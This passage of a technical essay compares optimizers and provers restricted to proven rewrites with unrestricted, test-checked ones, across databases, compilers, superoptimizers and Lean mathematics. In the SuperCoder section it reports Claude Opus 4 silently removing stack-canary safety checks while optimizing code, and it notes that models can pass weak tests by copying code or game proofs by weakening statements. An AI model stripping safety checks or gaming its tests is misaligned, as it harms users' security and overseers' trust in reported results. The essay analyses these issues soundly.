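| TPC-H | 69.8 | 32.6 | 42.8 | 26.1 |
| DSB | 32.6 | 9.1 | 13.5 | 6.1 |
| Calcite | 23.9 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 10.0 |

QUITE's mean times were 20%, 33% and 41% below those of the best rule-bound system. Missing rules are probably the main reason. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a query recalculates the same average for every row it examines. Rewriting it to calculate the averages once and store them made it 37.5 times as fast. They argue that the usual rules cannot express this change because it concerns the order of evaluation and the sharing of intermediate results.

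Performance also depends on how a system searches for rules to apply. *R-Bot* did best among the rule-bound systems on TPC-H but took more than twice as long as *LLM-R2* on DSB. If the two systems use similar rules, much of that difference must come from which rules they selected.

The best rule-bound system and QUITE had nearly the same median query time on two of the three benchmarks: 9.25 and 9.28 seconds on TPC-H, and 3.82 and 3.78 on DSB. QUITE's median was much lower only on Calcite, at 1.22 seconds against 2.05. Its advantage in the mean on TPC-H and DSB comes from a minority of very slow queries that the rules did not fix.

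Removing the restriction to rules did not by itself guarantee better results. On TPC-H and DSB, even the best single agent was slower than the best rule-bound system, although it had the same database statistics and QUITE's tool for correcting queries. The choice of model also mattered far more without rules. On DSB, the rule-bound *LLM-R2* averaged between 9.1 and 10.5 seconds with three different models. QUITE averaged 6.1 seconds when it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for its decisions and 31.4 seconds when it used GPT-4o, barely faster than the original queries. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones might make a system like QUITE more dependable.

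QUITE also makes mistakes that a sound set of rules would exclude. Its rewrites returned the same results as the originals for all the TPC-H queries, 96.8% of the DSB queries and 98.3% of the Calcite queries. This test compares results on one set of data, so it could miss rewrites that give different results on other data. Of the 156 DSB queries, QUITE made about 59 at least 10% faster and rewrote 5 incorrectly. Someone who thinks one wrong query outweighs 12 faster ones would do better not to use QUITE on DSB. The running times don't reflect these errors, because Song and colleagues gave each wrong rewrite the running time of the original query.

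### When exact equivalence is too strict

Even a complete set of rules can exclude useful programs if every step must preserve the exact result. According to Zhan and colleagues, the 2021 tensor optimizer PET permits transformations that are only partly equivalent and then generates corrections that restore full equivalence.

Suppose a program applies a filter three pixels wide to two images, each 100 pixels wide, and the GPU processes one wide image faster than two narrow ones. Joining the images side by side gives wrong values where the filter straddles the seam, which affects 2 of the 200 columns. An optimizer that requires every step to preserve equivalence cannot join them. An optimizer like PET can join them, run the filter once and recompute the two wrong columns, so the final result is exact. With a filter 51 pixels wide, 50 columns would need correction, and the repair might take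 more time than the join saves.

PET's extra freedom therefore applies only to intermediate steps. A strict optimizer could reach the same program if somebody proved a single rule that joins the images and repairs the seam. EquiForge's repair rule for attention similarly starts from a provisional maximum and corrects the sum later. When the correction is part of the rewrite rule, a strict optimizer misses the program only because it lacks that rule, which people can add.

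Floating-point arithmetic, the way computers usually represent real numbers, is a harder case because reordering a sum can change the final result. In the common 64-bit format, 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁷, so (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ gives 0, while (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 gives 1. A compiler that must preserve the exact result cannot reorder the sum. The fast-math option in GCC and Clang permits reordering as though the arithmetic were exact.

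Requiring exact results can greatly slow a loop that adds up a list. Suppose a processor takes four cycles to finish an addition but can start a new one every cycle. Adding 1,000 numbers in order takes about 4,000 cycles because each addition has to wait for the previous total. Keeping four separate totals and combining them at the end takes about 1,000 cycles, but it changes the order of the additions and may change the last digits of the answer. In general, a better search or a longer list of exact rules cannot recover this speed.

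Zhan and colleagues chose the looser standard. Their algebraic rules hold for real numbers, and they checked the final outputs against the original program with a relative error tolerance of 0.01. A checker that required identical digits would reject many of the reordered sums behind EquiForge's attention kernels. But reordering can also do harm. Kahan summation, a method for adding long lists accurately, calculates the rounding error of each addition as ((s + y) − s) − y. For real numbers this is always zero, so fast-math allows a compiler to delete the correction. The alternative is to specify a permitted error and prove that the new program stays within it, which is more work than proving an identity about real numbers.

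*Undefined behaviour*, meaning situations for which the C and C++ standards impose no requirements, lets compilers rewrite whole-number arithmetic more freely. For example, replacing (x·2)/2 with x can change the result. If x is a 32-bit signed integer equal to 1,500,000,000, then x·2 is too large to fit. On an ordinary processor it wraps around to a negative number, and halving that gives −647,483,648. C still permits the replacement because signed integer overflow is undefined, so the compiler may assume it never happens.

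The same kind of assumption can remove a safety check. In one version of the Linux kernel, a function used a pointer and only then tested whether it was null. Using a null pointer is undefined behavior in C, so the compiler deleted the test as unnecessary, which created a security hole.

Popescu and Lopes (2025), in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, measured how much performance compilers gain by exploiting undefined behaviour. They used a single compiler, LLVM 16, with 18 settings that each stop it from exploiting one kind of undefined behaviour, including 12 settings they added themselves. They ran 129 performance tests from 24 programs on Intel, AMD and ARM processors, with each setting separately and with all 18 together, and ignored differences of up to 2% as noise. LLVM is not a verified compiler, but the experiment isolates the effect of a stricter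 standard of equivalence much better than a comparison of CompCert with GCC does.

The average gains from exploiting undefined behaviour were minimal. Exploiting one kind of undefined behaviour can speed up a particular kind of loop by as much as 40% on some processors, but few programs spend most of their time in such loops. Modern processors can also often execute a few extra instructions without taking longer. On ARM, the stricter compiler even produced faster programs on average when it used link-time optimization, which analyses a whole program at once instead of one file at a time.

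Some programs slowed down. Of the 12 that Popescu and Lopes examined in detail, simdjson, which reads data files, slowed the most, losing 13% of its performance. LLVM normally assumes that an object's address is valid, so it can move a read from that object to before a loop starts. Without the assumption, the program read the value again on every pass. Link-time optimization recovered the loss because it let the compiler trace where the object came from and prove that the address was valid.

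They judged that five other slowdowns, of between 2% and 4%, could be eliminated with moderate changes to LLVM. In one, the compiler added an instruction that creates no extra work on Intel and AMD processors, but its rule of thumb for combining functions counted the instruction as if it did. In another, the compiler could no longer assume that a loop would end. LLVM 19 can already handle some such loops by testing the necessary condition at run time.

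Popescu and Lopes considered the losses unrecoverable in only two of the 12 cases, where they were 4% and 3%. The 4% loss, again in simdjson, came from ignoring programmers' hints that some condition always holds or that some line is never reached. An analysis may not be able to work out these facts from the code. A compiler confined to proven rewrites would have to get a proof of each hint from the programmer or give up the speedup the hint allows.

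## Superoptimizers that search freely and check each result

A *superoptimizer* searches for the fastest code equivalent to a given piece of code, without a list of rewrite rules. It follows the checked-result design because it can propose any sequence of instructions, but a sequence may replace the original only if it passes a check.

### Propose, test, prove

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, give an example of a rewrite that few people would spot:

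> ((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 → (x & 94) ⊕ 53

The operation ⊕ flips the bits of x wherever the constant has a 1 in binary. The operation & keeps the bits of x wherever the constant has a 1 and sets the others to 0. The rewrite saves one operation out of three. If x is an 8-bit number, from 0 to 255, a superoptimizer could find the rewrite as follows:

1. **Propose.** It lists every expression of the form (x & m) ⊕ c. There are 256 choices for each constant, so there are 65,536 candidates.
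2. **Test.** The original gives 53 when x is 0, so c must be 53. It gives 107 when x is 255, so m must be 94. Two tests have eliminated all but one candidate.
3. **Prove.** It asks a solver whether any x makes the two expressions differ. If none does, they are equivalent.

The proof is necessary because a wrong candidate can pass both tests. If only the last 8 bits are kept, x·202 + 53 also gives 53 at x = 0 and 107 at x = 255. A solver would reject it with a counterexample such as x = 1, where the original gives 53 and the candidate gives 255. The superoptimizer can then add x = 1 to its tests.

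For (x & 94) ⊕ 53, no counterexample exists. The original equals (x & 94) ⊕ (173 & 94) ⊕ 57, and the constants combine to give 53. With 8 bits, a computer could simply try all 256 inputs. With 64 bits, trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. An SMT solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, instead turns the question into logical constraints and looks for a contradiction. ("SMT" stands for satisfiability modulo theories.)

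The solver may time out, in which case a sound optimizer rejects the candidate. Users must also trust the solver, which is far larger than Lean's kernel.

### From Massalin to Minotaur

Massalin's original superoptimizer (1987) enumerated short instruction sequences. It tested equivalence probabilistically, a method that fast solvers later replaced, according to *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020). Denali (2002) used theorem proving to direct the search towards a goal. STOKE (2013) searched randomly through x86 programs, which let it handle longer code than enumeration could.

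Souper brought the approach to LLVM. *PrediPrune* (2025) describes how Souper picks an instruction that returns an integer, collects the instructions it depends on, and generates up to several hundred replacements for the solver to check. *PrediPrune* adds a machine-learning model that discards some candidates before they reach the solver. A bad prediction may lose a speedup, but it can't let an incorrect rewrite through.

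Checking equivalence doesn't measure speed, so Souper estimates it with a formula. In one test reported in *Souper* (2017), the tool made the Clang compiler 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower. Compiling a program with Souper for the first time often took 5 to 25 times as long as normal. Souper stores what it finds, though, and compiling LLVM with those stored results took nine minutes, compared with eight without Souper.

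Minotaur extends the search to instructions that process several numbers at once. Liu, Mada and Regehr (2023) report average speedups of 7.3% on tests of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and 1.5% on SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of programs. They verified every optimization, and LLVM has since adopted several. The speedups are a rough lower bound on the speed LLVM lost through missing rules, because Minotaur could find only improvements that its search covered and its checker could verify.

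### Where the proof runs out

The number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the code. If there are 50 choices for each instruction, there are 125,000 sequences of three instructions and about 10¹⁷ sequences of ten. At a million tests per second, testing all the three-instruction sequences takes an eighth of a second, while testing all the ten-instruction sequences takes about 3,000 years. A language model can avoid this problem by writing a plausible long program directly, but the checker still has to verify it.

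Loops are a major obstacle because they may run any number of times, while code without loops becomes a formula of fixed size. To verify a loop, the checker needs either a limit on the number of repetitions or a statement that remains true after each one, and such a statement can be hard to find. Souper avoids loops and branches entirely, and the usual datasets in the field consist of loop-free fragments of 2 to 15 instructions. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) slightly overstate the limitation when they write that reliance on formal verification has restricted superoptimizers to small, loop-free programs, since Churchill and colleagues published *Sound loop superoptimization for Google Native Client* in 2017.

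Memory is difficult to check because a read can depend on any earlier write to the same address, and the checker may be unable to determine whether two addresses are the same. Hydra, which is built on Souper and turns individual rewrites into general rules, excludes both memory and floating-point instructions.

Floating-point arithmetic makes even simple proofs slow. In *Axon*, Kothari, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a solver check the same tensor rewrite with real numbers and with floating-point numbers. The checks took 0.15 seconds and 247.75 seconds respectively, a difference of about 1,650 times. They therefore prove their rewrites for real numbers and only test the effects of rounding, by running the finished program on random inputs and comparing the results with a reference.

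Some systems accept a weaker proof when the solver runs out of time. Liao and colleagues use Alive2 to check rules, and when it times out, they halve the width of the numbers and try again. A rule accepted this way is proven only for the narrower numbers. For example, replacing x & 255 with x is correct for 8-bit numbers but wrong for 16-bit ones. Alive2 would easily catch that error at 16 bits, so the risk is with rules too complicated to check at full width.

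### SuperCoder: tests instead of a proof

Wei and colleagues gave up the proof to optimize whole programs. They collected 8,072 C programs from programming competitions and compiled them with GCC at -O3, a high level of optimization. The resulting assembly averages 130 lines per program and includes loops. A language model receives the C code and GCC's assembly and must write a faster version. Its version counts as correct if it produces the right output on every test, about nine per program. If it fails a test or runs more slowly than GCC's, the system keeps GCC's version and records a speedup of 1×.

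On the 200 programs set aside for evaluation, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests 51.5% of the time, with an average speedup of 1.43×. Since failures count as 1×, its successful programs must have averaged about 1.8×. Wei and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller model, with a reward equal to the speedup if a program passed every test and zero otherwise. The trained model, which they named SuperCoder, raised the pass rate from 61.4% to 95.0% and the average speedup from 1.10× to 1.46×. Choosing the fastest correct program out of eight attempts raised its average speedup to 1.93×.

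The pass rate before training is less impressive than it looks, because a model could pass the tests by copying GCC's code. At least three-quarters of the untrained model's answers brought no speedup, so more than a third of all its answers passed without being faster.

An incorrect program can also pass all nine tests. If the tests are a random sample of inputs, a program that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 39% chance of passing them all, and one that is wrong on 1% has a 91% chance. The tests execute 96.2% of the lines of code on average, more than many test suites do, but a line can run correctly on one input and fail on another. Models newer than Claude Opus 4, which dates from 2025, would probably make fewer mistakes, but passing nine tests would still not show that their programs were correct.

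In roughly a quarter of the programs that Claude Opus 4 successfully changed, it removed the stack canary, a safety check that stops a program if an overflow has corrupted part of its memory. Tests with ordinary inputs won't detect the removal because those inputs never trigger the check. Whether a proof would detect it depends on the specification. The removal would be allowed by a proof of equivalence to the C source, because such an overflow is undefined behaviour in C, but not by a proof of equivalence to GCC's assembly, which stops the program when the check fails.

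Some of the model's improvements look easier to verify than others. In one example, GCC compiled a loop that counts the 1s in a 64-bit number, and Claude Opus 4 replaced the loop with a single processor instruction that does the same job. The loop can run at most 64 times, so a checker could in principle write out every repetition and compare the result with the instruction. This method would not work for a loop without a fixed limit.

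### Keeping the proof on larger programs

Axon is a superoptimizer for the tensor programs that run on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. It tries to swap neighbouring operations, and a solver must prove that each swap preserves the result for tensors of every size. Suppose a program multiplies each row i of a matrix X by a number r_i and then multiplies the whole matrix by another matrix W. Each entry of the answer satisfies:

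> Σₖ (X_ik · r_i) · W_kj = r_i · Σₖ X_ik · W_kj

The number r_i is the same in every term of the sum, so it can move outside. The chip can then calculate r and the matrix product at the same time on different units. Axon found this rewrite by itself. EquiForge has it as a fixed rule, and its largest speedup came from it. Kothari and colleagues say that several other optimizers share a set of 91 handwritten rules that doesn't include this rewrite.

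Axon's solver needs some facts about arithmetic, including the law that lets r_i move outside the sum. It has almost no facts about functions such as exp, except that exp(x) is positive, so it may reject correct rewrites that involve them. For example, FlashAttention's running sum depends on the identity exp(x − s) · exp(s − s′) = exp(x − s′), which Axon's solver could not prove from the few facts it has.

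Code with proven rewrites can be faster than code experts wrote by hand. Amazon had published handwritten programs for only two of the 20 benchmarks, a cumulative sum and a step that encodes word order in language models. Axon's versions were at least as fast at every size tested, with average gains of 7% and 6% and a maximum of 35%. Most of that gain probably came from dividing the data into better-sized pieces and choosing better instructions, because a single operation offers few opportunities for swaps. Swaps mattered more on four larger programs, whose average speed fell by 15% to 35% when Kothari and colleagues disabled swaps.

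Mirage, a competing system, tests equivalence on a finite set of inputs instead of proving it. Axon was 2% to 10% faster on average on the four benchmarks that both could handle. The two systems differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of requiring a proof, but the requirement evidently didn't stop Axon from being competitive. The proofs also took little time. The full search took between 5 minutes and 1.7 hours, and all the steps before compiling and timing the candidates, including most of the proofs, took less than 82 seconds of that.

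Cryptography also suits this approach because its core routines are short, run constantly and must be correct. CryptOpt (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) combines random search over programs with verified compilation for such routines.

Checkers can also handle some loops. *HEC* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2025) verifies changes such as *unrolling*, which copies the body of a loop so that the loop needs fewer iterations, and *fusion*, which merges two loops. It puts both versions of a program into one e-graph and applies rewrite rules. If the two versions end up in the same class, they are equivalent. Fixed rules can't cover every way of unrolling a loop, so HEC generates new rules for the loops it finds and uses Z3 to check that each rule meets the necessary conditions.

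HEC took 38 minutes to verify a pair of programs that totaled 108,012 lines and differed in their arithmetic and logic rather than in their loops. Most of the loop changes took less than a minute to verify, but the time grew exponentially when one unrolled loop was nested inside another, and some of those cases exceeded the time limit.

HEC also found two kinds of error in mlir-opt, a widely used optimization tool. In one, a loop counted from n + 10 up to 2n. When n is 5, the loop starts at 15 and ends at 10, so it should not run, but it ran once after mlir-opt unrolled it.

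HEC can only prove equivalence with the patterns it has, so it reports two equivalent programs as not equivalent if the proof needs a transformation it lacks. The missing-rule problem has therefore partly moved from the optimizer, which can propose anything, to the checker. That is still an improvement, because one general pattern in a checker can verify changes that an optimizer found in many different ways. But Yin and colleagues' soundness guarantee assumes that the patterns, including any added later, are correct.

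### Turning one rewrite into a rule

A checked rewrite is more useful if the compiler can reuse it without calling the solver again. The rewrite at the start of this section works only for the constants 173, 94 and 57. Its general form is:

> ((x ⊕ A) & B) ⊕ C → (x & B) ⊕ D, where D = (A & B) ⊕ C

For 8-bit numbers, this one rule covers more than 16 million combinations of A, B and C.

Liao and colleagues built a system called LPG that uses a language model to find such rules. The model replaces constants with symbols, simplifies the pattern and loosens the conditions under which the rule applies. Alive2 checks the results, and another tool estimates whether the new code takes less computation. LPG generalized 90 of 102 rewrites taken from reports by LLVM users and developers. Of the 81 that involved only integers, LPG generalized 74, while Hydra, which searches without a language model,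 generalized 35.

The model must often find conditions that ordinary algebra doesn't need. One rewrite replaces the test 2x − 1 = 0 with x = 0.5. The general version replaces 2x + C = 0 with x = −C/2, but in floating-point arithmetic this is safe only if C is finite and halving it loses no information. LPG's rule includes both conditions. LPG generalized 12 of the 16 floating-point rewrites. In some of the failures, its proposed rules missed similar subtleties, such as the difference between 0 and −0, and Alive2 found counterexamples to them. In one other case, Alive2 could not reach a verdict because it did not fully support the floating-point functions involved.

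Liao and colleagues kept only examples that had already passed verification, so Alive2 could check all the original rewrites. These results therefore don't measure how many useful rewrites Alive2 can check.

### How much speed a checker gives up

When the checker can verify the answer, a better proposer recovers much of the lost performance. Liao and colleagues ran LPG with four Qwen3 language models on 62 rewrites reported after the models' training cutoff. The weakest model generalized 28 of them and the strongest 53. The checking process was the same for all four, so the weaker models failed mostly because they didn't find a rule, rather than because a proof was required.

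A better proposer does not help if the checker can't verify the programs it proposes. Wei and colleagues had no equivalence checker that could handle their programs, so they could not measure how much speedup would be lost by requiring proofs. Their analysis of Claude Opus 4's changes allows a rough estimate. The model restructured loops in 68.2% of the programs it successfully changed, so a checker that rejected all of these would leave at most 31.8%. If the same share applied to SuperCoder and the gains were spread evenly, its average speedup would fall from 1.46× to about 1.15×.

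The actual speedup could be lower, because changes to loops may bring the largest gains and a checker would also reject some of the other programs. It could be higher if the optimizer kept the original loop and accepted the other improvements to the same program. A checker for assembly code that handled common loop changes, as HEC does for another language, would recover some of the lost speedup.

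## Mathematics proved in Lean and mathematics proved in prose

In mathematics, researchers can study proofs of the same theorem with or without the restriction. A language model can write the proof in prose, which a person or another model must judge, or in Lean. A checker for compiled code may be unable to handle loops at all, but Lean can in principle check almost any argument that mathematicians accept, provided somebody writes it out in enough detail. The restriction therefore reduces capability mainly because supplying that detail takes work.

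### The same theorems in both languages

*MA-ProofBench* consists of 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, the study of limits, integrals and infinite processes. Half are undergraduate exercises, and half come from PhD qualifying exams. Human experts wrote the Lean statement of each theorem, and three other experts translated it back into ordinary mathematics as a check, so the models only had to supply proofs. For each of three models, the table shows how many theorems it proved, out of 100 at each level, in a single prose attempt and in at least one of 32 Lean attempts.

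| Model | Undergraduate, prose | Undergraduate, Lean | PhD, prose | PhD, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 did best in Lean, proving 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the PhD ones with eight attempts. It judged the other models' prose proofs but wrote none of its own, so the gap between its performance in Lean and in prose is unknown.

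Taken literally, these figures mean that a Lean-only rule costs GLM-5.1 nearly everything it can do in analysis. One of the undergraduate theorems shows where the extra difficulty comes from. It concerns a function f whose absolute value has a finite integral, and a measure μ, which gives the size of a set. The theorem says that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the integral of |f| over any set E is less than ε whenever μ(E) < δ. A prose proof takes three lines:

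1. Choose a number N so large that the integral of |f| over the points where |f| > N is less than ε/2.
2. Let δ = ε/(2N).
3. If μ(E) < δ, the points of E where |f| > N contribute less than ε/2, and the remaining points contribute at most N·μ(E), which is also less than ε/2.

A Lean version of the same argument must spell out much that a human grader takes for granted. Line 1 relies on a convergence theorem, which the model must cite by its exact name in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Line 3 splits an integral, which requires a proof that the set where |f| > N is measurable. Line 3 also multiplies N by μ(E), and Lean stores these as different types of number because the measure of a set can be infinite. The proof must therefore convert one type to the other and show that the values involved are finite.

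The models' most common errors were inventing plausible names for Mathlib theorems that don't exist and leaving proofs unfinished. Sometimes they inserted *sorry*, a Lean placeholder for a missing proof, and sometimes they handed a hard inequality to an automatic tool that can only deal with linear ones. They also used real theorem names without opening the part of the library that contains them, and confused ordinary real numbers with the kind that can be infinite. On the PhD theorems, Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly failed by leaving proofs unfinished, which suggests that a model that knows the library better still has trouble finishing a long argument.

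Lean correctly rejected all of these proofs, which were incomplete or meaningless as written, even where the idea behind them was sound.

The test also made Lean harder to use than it normally is. Each attempt was a single, independent text of at most 32,000 tokens, so a model that misremembered a theorem's name never saw the resulting error message. People who write Lean proofs compile them constantly and look up names, and hardly anyone could write a page of correct Lean without doing either.

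Newer models do better under similar conditions but still fail most whole exercises. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui et al., 2026) divides textbook solutions to 3,015 analysis exercises into 26,116 steps, about nine per exercise. A model proving one step may assume everything the solution established earlier. On a sample of 280 steps and the exercises they came from, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 79% of the steps but 13% of the exercises in one attempt. With eight attempts, it proved 88% of the steps and 21% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4.8 also reached 88% on the steps but 14% on the exercises.

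Xie and colleagues had a Lean proof of every step and exercise, so Lean and its library were sufficient. The models failed to find or write proofs that exist. A limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt probably caused more failures on the longer exercises.

### Why repair changes the result

The difference between steps and exercises is roughly what one would expect if errors accumulate. Suppose a proof has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

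> chance of writing the whole proof correctly = pⁿ

With p = 0.79 and n = 9, the chance is 12%, close to the 13% that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved. The agreement is partly luck, because exercises differ in length and some steps are much harder than others.

A model that has to start again after every failure needs 1/pⁿ complete attempts on average. If it can keep the steps that Lean accepted and repair only the ones that failed, it needs about n/p attempts at single steps. For a proof of nine steps, starting again takes about 8 complete attempts, or 75 steps, while repair takes about 11 steps. For a proof of 100 steps, starting again takes about 17 billion complete attempts, while repair takes about 127 steps. This comparison overstates the benefit of repair, since a model that has failed at a step once is more likely to fail at it again, and a proof with a bad plan needs a new plan. But it explains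 why a model can prove almost nothing in a test without repair when it could prove a lot with access to a compiler.

Results on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems stated in Lean, show the effect. The problems come from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The table gives a selection of the results collected in *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026), and some of the costs are that paper's own estimates. A tool call is one use of an outside program, such as the Lean compiler or a library search.

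| System | Method | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | One attempt, at most 10 tool calls | 4.2% | under $1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1,024 attempts | 7.0% | about $18 |
| AxProverBase, using Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 tool calls | 54.3% | $12.60 |
| Aleph, using GPT-5.2, $100 limit | 1,834 tool calls on average | 74.4% | $23 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 GPU-days per problem | 86.5% | about $168 |
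| Aleph, using GPT-5.2, $1,400 limit | Up to three attempts | 99.4% | $68 |

GPT-5 solved 4% of the problems with a handful of tool calls, while Aleph, which uses the closely related GPT-5.2, solved 74% with nearly two thousand. The newer model accounts for some of that improvement, but probably not most of it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 cost almost as much per problem as the cheaper version of Aleph and solved 7% with a thousand attempts.

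Soltani Moakhar and colleagues built Theo, a system in which Claude models plan, write and repair a proof. One agent writes a proof in prose, and another reads it and asks about every gap until it has no more questions. The system then breaks the proof into lemmas and proves the main theorem assuming those lemmas before it tries to prove the lemmas themselves. This order saves effort because a lemma can look reasonable and still be too weak, which only becomes clear when a proof uses it. When an attempt fails, the system diagnoses the problem, such as a missing assumption, and changes the plan. A separate tool rejects any proof that alters the theorem's statement by even one character, so the prover can't succeed by proving something easier.

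Theo proved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench, which implies with 95% confidence a success rate of at least 91% on the full set. The sample would have cost about $29 per problem at list prices but cost less than $5 on a flat-rate subscription.

Aleph solved 668 of PutnamBench's 672 problems, so a system free of the Lean requirement could solve at most four more. Some problems still take much more money and time than others. According to Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, another system that gave a coding agent access to Lean solved all twelve problems from the 2025 competition, but one of them cost $1,000, and running times reached 34 hours. Putnam problems also have published solutions, so a model may have seen the mathematics before and needed only to translate it into Lean. PutnamBench is therefore a better test of writing Lean than of discovering proofs.

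### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, sets six new problems every year. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, and a separate geometry system on that year's problems. Together they solved four and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, while students have nine hours for all six.

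At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported scoring 35 points, enough for gold, with systems that wrote their proofs in prose, so nobody had to translate anything into a formal language. Asher (2025), posting in the Lean community's chat archive, noted that OpenAI's model used no tools, including Lean. The model had about as much time to think as the students did, although OpenAI didn't say how much computing power it used.

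Aristotle, a system built around Lean proof search, also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. By then, having to prove everything in Lean did not affect the medal result, though it may well have affected the cost. Aristotle also has a component that reasons informally and proposes lemmas for the Lean search, and a dedicated geometry solver. Like Theo, it works out much of the mathematics in prose and uses Lean to decide which parts to keep.

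Olympiad problems also show that a proof checker alone cannot judge whether a question has been answered. Many of them ask for an answer as well as a proof, for example "Find all real numbers x such that x² = 2x." Lean checks statements, so somebody has to turn the question into one. If the statement already contains the answer, 0 and 2, the prover doesn't have to find it. If the prover may fill in the answer itself, it can write "the set of all x such that x² = 2x", which is correct and easy to prove but useless. A person or another program has to decide whether the answer is explicit enough. This difficulty doesn't arise in prose, because the model finds the answer and the grader recognizes it.

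### Proving in prose and formalizing afterwards

A system can also search entirely in prose and translate the result into Lean once it has a complete argument. The restriction then applies only to what the system may publish, so it can reason in any form. The alternative is to look for a Lean proof from the start. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, reports what it describes as the first large-scale test of that method on open problems.

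For ten results published in August 2026, OpenAI wrote the proofs in prose before formalizing them. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The results include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a long-standing claim about which groups are determined by their associated operator algebras.

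Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean code contains no *sorry* and took this to mean that every step is fully verified. That is nearly right, but a Lean proof without *sorry* can still depend on added axioms, statements its author tells Lean to accept without proof, so a careful reader also checks the list of axioms.

OpenAI says that finding the arguments took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Its wording suggests a total for all ten, but Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, reads it as up to $2,000 for each. He also points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. The figure covers only the search, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) found a running time of one week for the formalization in the repository's metadata.

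In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* gives OpenAI's figures as about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 to formalize and verify it, so formalizing and verifying added about 19% to the time. This is the closest available measurement of how much time formalization adds to a research result, but it is a single case and the company's own account.

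On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, without waiting to formalize all of them. They form 372 families of related results, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites the repository. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that about half the results were released without full verification. The two figures differ slightly and may not measure the same thing.

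A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Lean would have rejected a complete and faithful formalization with a wrong sign in a step that the proof needed, so the error could not have spread to the other two papers.

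If each family in this release has one main result, a Lean-only rule would have allowed about 156 results (42%) and withheld the other 216. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If 95% of the 216 are correct, releasing them is worthwhile for anyone who thinks that one wrong result does less harm than 19 correct ones do good. Three withdrawals out of 722 would suggest an error rate much lower than 5%, but OpenAI found the error behind them within a day in its own audit, and outside experts will need far longer to read the rest.

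OpenAI says it will keep adding formalizations, so a strict rule would also have delayed these results more than it excluded them. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

The unverified results also take up other people's time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. In February, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that correctness in such cases is hard to establish without expert review. A company can find experts to check a few proofs, but there may not be enough experts with time to check hundreds.

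Checking the proofs in Lean would not have resolved every complaint, because Lean checks only whether each step is correct, and a correct proof can still teach readers nothing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

### The price of translating a paper

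Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used Theo to formalize seven research papers, five from a leading conference in theoretical computer science and two by OpenAI. At list prices, the seven runs would have cost $13,681, an average of about $2,000 each. The cheapest was OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, at $438. The most expensive was a 2010 paper on separating two overlapping bell curves, at $4,527. The researchers instead paid about $1,200 over six months for flat-rate subscriptions.

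These sums don't cover whole papers. The runs formalized the main theorems and whatever those theorems depended on, but none of the algorithms. For the paper on bell curves, this left out the headline result, an efficient method for learning the two curves from data. The totals also exclude the time of the human experts who checked the statements.

Even so, the price is low enough that OpenAI's 58% seems surprising. At $2,000 each, formalizing the other 216 main results would cost a little over $400,000, which is not much for a company of that size. OpenAI may not have had time, since the model produced the results so recently. Some of the proofs may also have gaps that prevent formalization, and in some fields Mathlib may lack the definitions needed even to state the theorem.

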